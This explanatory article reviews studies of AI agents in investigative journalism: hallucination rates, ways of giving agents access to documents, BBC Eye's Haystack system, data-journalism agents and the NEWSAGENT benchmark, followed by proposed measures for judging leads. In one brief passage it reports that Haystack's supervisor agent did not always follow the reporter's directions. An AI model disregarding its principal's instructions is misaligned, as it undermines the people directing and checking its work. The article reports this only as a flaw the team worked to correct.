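GPT-OSS had a 92% support rate on the environmental documents, but its index of 22.50 is equivalent to more than seven critical hallucinations per report. It often referred to facts and documents that it hadn't retrieved. Hagar and colleagues suspect that it drew on its training data, which probably covered AI's environmental impact much better than the golf course. If so, a model may be safer on obscure files than on a famous case, where it can confuse its training data with the documents it retrieved.

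Merging the reports didn't correct their errors. Qwen, the most reliable model, also added two severe hallucinations and an invalid citation to its final report on the golf course. In that collection, the agents mostly followed the main themes of building plans and permits and overlooked less typical documents, which is a serious weakness if the story is in one of them.

The study shows that searching documents on a laptop is practical, but each result comes from a single run with six or seven reports. The study also didn't compare the models' leads with those a reporter would have found.

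### Overconfident interpretation

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested commercial tools on 300 documents about efforts to ban TikTok in the United States. Half were news articles, and nearly all the rest were legal documents. The five questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments to a detailed one about particular court cases, and the researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100, so it gave 10 responses, while Gemini and Google's NotebookLM gave 15 each.

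Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which cites a passage for its claims. The samples are too small to show that NotebookLM really hallucinates less. The tests date from July and August 2025, so newer versions may have different error rates.

A few hallucinations were invented quotations, but most were confident interpretations that the documents didn't support. Some were unsupported descriptions of a document's purpose or audience. Others were opinions presented as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT described a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that wasn't in the cited document.

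Losing an attribution can be dangerous in an investigation. If a witness statement says that an official took a bribe, leaving out the witness turns the claim into an accusation that the newspaper would have to prove. Checking only names and amounts would miss this error, because they could all match the document. Reporters also need to check who made each claim and how certain that person was.

### Does cheaper searching produce weaker leads?

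In November, Hagar's *FieldGuide* (2026) compared three ways of giving an agent access to 38 documents from the Chicago police. The agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, could read the original files, use a search tool that returned matching passages, or use FieldGuide, a map of the collection's topics with tools for reading short extracts. It did five tasks with each method, including summarizing a use-of-force report and suggesting five story leads. Three people rated the 15 leads from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

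| Access | Minutes, all tasks | Tokens, in millions | Errors found | Lead quality | Newsworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 10.1 | 2.12 | 3 | 3.60 | 3.40 |
| Passage search | 7.6 | 2.49 | 2 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| FieldGuide | 6.0 | 1.54 | 4 | 2.73 | 2.80 |

FieldGuide was the fastest and used the fewest tokens, but the leads from the original files had the highest ratings. Hagar suggests that selective reading may miss odd details and connections between distant documents. The evidence is weak, because each method produced only five leads and the three raters, one of whom was Hagar, often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.38 for quality and 0.22 for newsworthiness, on a scale where, as with kappa, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

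The ratings also didn't measure whether the leads were true. The most serious error in the study was in the highest-rated leads, where the agent mistook part of an ammunition purchase for the whole and greatly understated the number of rounds.

### How BBC Eye checked its agents

BBC Eye, the BBC's investigations team, used a multi-agent system called Haystack to study Russian nationalist groups on social media, as members of the team describe in the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*. Haystack collected 10,000 posts from more than ten groups and made 55,000 assessments of them, such as whether a post described a raid on migrants.

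The team checked and adjusted the agents as it worked:

- **Supervisor:** This agent passed tasks to the others but didn't always follow the reporter's directions. The team gave it examples of correct behaviour and had it ask questions when a request was unclear.
- **Assessment:** Journalists reviewed the labels and the model's reasons for them, then revised the prompts. Options such as "probably" and "probably not" worked less well than "yes", "no" and "not sure".
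- **Whole process:** The team considered letting the agents collect, assess and analyse posts from a single prompt. It found that they guessed less when a reporter gave instructions at each stage.

Reporters also checked the evidence for the hundreds of leads that Haystack produced. But the team hasn't published error rates for any of the agents, so outsiders can't tell how much the changes helped.

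Checking leads by hand removes false ones but doesn't reveal what the system missed. Suppose the assessment agent flags 500 of the 10,000 posts as describing raids, and reporters confirm 450. They then read a random 200 of the other 9,500 posts and find four that describe raids. That suggests the agent missed about 190 such posts and found about 70% of the total (450 of 640). This check matters most for counts. A reporter can verify a single post before quoting it, but a claim that one group organised more raids than another could be wrong if the agent misses more posts from one group than from the other.

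### Can agents write the story?

*Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns a dataset into an interactive article. One of its seven agents links each claim to the code or web page behind it. The researchers compared the system's articles with 18 that The Economist, the visual journalism site The Pudding and the data community TidyTuesday had published from the same data.

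Another company's coding agent could trace 93% of the claims in the system's articles, compared with 25% in the articles written by people. The test measured whether claims could be traced to their origin, not whether they were true. The agent was given the system's record of its work, but for the human articles it had to guess from the data and text alone how the writers had reached their figures.

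Fifty-three members of the public each read one pair of articles without being told which was which. They gave the system's articles an average of 4.21 out of 7 and the human-written ones 3.38, and 39 readers preferred the system's version. The system had its biggest lead on transparency and only tied with The Pudding's articles. The panel that displayed the evidence may have helped readers guess which article came from the AI. The readers weren't journalists, and they judged the finished articles, not whether an editor would publish them.

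The system covered about half of the claims in the human articles. It didn't always find these points independently, because it could search the web and 14 of its 18 articles cited the human article they were competing with. Some of what it missed came from reporting. In an article about repair cafés, the journalist blamed manufacturers for making products hard to fix. The system used the data to rank which items people managed to repair, and couldn't have learned from it who was responsible.

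*Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced NEWSAGENT, which tests how agents choose background for a news story. It has 6,237 tasks based on BBC and Associated Press articles. The agent gets a headline, a date and first-hand material such as quotations. It then searches for earlier facts, adds or removes them and writes the article.

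The agents' choices differed greatly from the journalists'. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of only 0.23 for the background it retrieved. But different choices aren't necessarily worse, and the human articles didn't have the highest win rate when GPT-4 compared articles in pairs. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's on 72% of 283 comparisons when it judged six qualities separately, and on 53% when it gave a single overall verdict.

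In NEWSAGENT, no agent removed a fact from its draft, although the software allowed it. This would be worrying in an investigation, because investigators have to drop leads that later evidence undermines. NEWSAGENT doesn't test this directly, because its background facts come from published news articles and agents had little reason to doubt them.

### Measures for leads

These studies suggest five measures that fit investigative work better than accuracy does.

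To measure the **share of leads confirmed**, reporters check all the leads, or a random sample, and record each as confirmed, false or unresolved. Counting unresolved leads as false would penalise an agent when nobody can obtain the evidence, while leaving them out would reward vague suspicions.

Evaluators give the agent the documents from a past news investigation, block its web access and count how many of the reporters' findings it recovers. The investigation should have been published after the model's training ended, so that the findings weren't in its training data. Evaluators should also include document collections in which reporters found nothing, to see whether the agent invents a story.

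**Novelty** is the share of confirmed leads that no one had reported by a fixed date. A person has to judge it, because headline searches can miss earlier coverage and duplicate matching can wrongly flag new pages as old.

**Checking time.** The total should include time spent on false leads:

hours per useful lead = total hours of checking / leads that are both confirmed and new.

Confirming a single meeting mentioned in an email may require flight logs or other records, so the agent's running time is usually a small part of the time the work takes.

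**Severity of error.** On Hagar's scale, citing the wrong page is a minor error, citing the wrong document is moderate, and inventing a person or event is severe. Evaluations of investigative work also need a category for false links between a real person and wrongdoing. Evaluators should report these false links separately, since an average could hide one among many harmless mistakes.

Suppose two agents search the same files, and each lead takes two hours to check:

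| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leads | 100 | 30 |
| Confirmed | 20 (20%) | 15 (50%) |
| Confirmed and new | 12 | 9 |
| Known findings recovered in a separate test | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Total checking time | 200 hours | 60 hours |
| Hours per useful lead | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| False links to wrongdoing | 6 | 1 |

A large newsroom that can check every lead would get three more stories from X than from Y. A local paper with 60 hours to spare could check only 30 of X's leads and would expect about four to be useful, compared with nine from Y.

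The large newsroom also has to consider that its checks might miss some false links. If the checks catch 95% of them, the newsroom would publish an average of 0.3 false accusations per investigation with X and 0.05 with Y. Over 20 similar investigations, that is six people wrongly accused with X and one with Y.
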